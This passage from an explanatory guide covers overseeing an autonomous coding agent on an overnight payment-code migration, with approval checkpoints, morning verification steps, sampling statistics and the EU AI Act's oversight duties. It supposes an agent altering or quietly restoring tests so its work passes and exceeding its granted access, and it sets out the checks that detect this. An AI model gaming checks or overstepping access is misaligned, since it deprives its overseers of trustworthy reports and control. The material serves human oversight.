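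When agents can act freely inside a sandbox, most of the safety depends on the sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that this approach cut permission prompts by 84%, but adds that it works only if the user has configured the sandbox correctly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since someone has to set up each new thing the agent needs.

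Experienced users seem to approve less and interrupt more. According to third-party notes at jc-aiwiki on an earlier Anthropic study, new users ran 20% of sessions on full automatic approval, while those with at least 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. The rate of interruptions rose from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users step in when something looks unusual. That is a sensible way to supervise an agent during the day, but an owner who is asleep can't do it, so her alerts have to interrupt the agent instead.

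For the payment service, four approvals are probably enough. The owner approves the task and its limits before ten o'clock, and the first ten migrated call sites before she goes to bed. In the morning she approves the merge and, separately, the release to customers. Every other action is either allowed without her approval or blocked. If the worker needs something more overnight, it writes the request in `blocked.md` and works on call sites that don't depend on it.

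### The morning after

At seven o'clock the owner has a pass, a review, an action log and changes at 200 call sites. She cancels the worker's keys and then goes through the evidence in this order:

1. She reads the changes to the tests. The folders `tests/` and `recordings/`, the list of call sites and `check.sh` should be identical to the copies she made at ten o'clock. She also looks at the settings that decide which tests run. If any of this has changed, the pass means little until she knows why.
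2. She copies the new source code to a clean machine, adds her own copies of the tests and runs `check.sh` again.
3. She runs the half of the recorded payments that the worker never saw.
4. She compares the action log with the limits. A test that the worker edited and then restored shows up here and not in step 1.
5. She reads a random sample of the call sites, which a script picks from `callsites.json` after the run has ended.

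The first four steps take perhaps an hour, much of it waiting for tests. The time for the fifth depends on how many call sites she covers. At three minutes each, 60 would take three hours and all 200 would take ten.

Suppose she reads 60 and finds nothing wrong. If a share *p* of the call sites were faulty, the chance of drawing 60 good ones would be about (1 − *p*)⁶⁰. She can rule out, at 95% confidence, any value of *p* that makes this chance smaller than 5%:

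(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 4.9%

Sixty clean call sites are therefore consistent with a fault rate of about 5%. (The formula given earlier for planted defects gives a limit of 6% because it uses a two-sided interval.) For a job with thousands of items, that estimate would be enough. Here the sample covers nearly a third of the 200 call sites, which lowers the limit slightly. If nine of the 200 were faulty, a sample of 60 would miss all nine 3.7% of the time, and if eight were faulty, it would miss them all 5.4% of the time. So she can rule out nine or more faulty call sites with 95% confidence, but not eight.

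Eight call sites that ship unpaid goods would be far too many, and if only one were faulty, the sample would have a 70% chance of missing it. Random samples often miss rare mistakes, though they are good at finding widespread ones. She should therefore read every call site that can release an order or pay a refund, however many there are, and draw the sample from the rest.

The calculation also assumes that she recognises every fault she reads. If she notices only half of them, finding none in 60 call sites is consistent with a fault rate of nearly 10%. After what happened to Anthropic's testers over 50 prompts, it would be wise for her to read in several short sittings and have a colleague plant a few faults to see whether she catches them.

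If none of the five steps finds a problem, she accepts and merges the work and sends a small share of live payments through the new version first, keeping the old one ready to take over.

She reruns the job if something failed for a reason she can state. Suppose the held-out recordings show that refunds in yen come out a hundred times too large. She adds a test for it, searches all 200 call sites for the same mistake, and starts the worker again from the last good version. The recordings that exposed the fault are no longer held out, so she has to record new ones for the next morning.

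She discards the work if the worker altered the tests to pass, if it exceeded its access, or if the sample contains several unrelated faults. In the last case, no single repair would fix them, and finding the remaining faults could take longer than a second night's run. After a breach of access, she keeps the logs and finds out how it happened before any worker runs again, even if the code looks fine. If she discards a run, she loses one night and some tokens. She should settle these rules before ten o'clock too, because in the morning she will be tempted to keep a finished migration.

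### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those used for hiring and for scoring individuals' credit. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations, so an approval button that people press 97% of the time may not be enough. Under Article 26, organisations using these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

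These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety rules cover. A coding agent is unlikely to count as high-risk just because it updates a payment library. A system that scores customers for credit would count, whether people or agents wrote its code.
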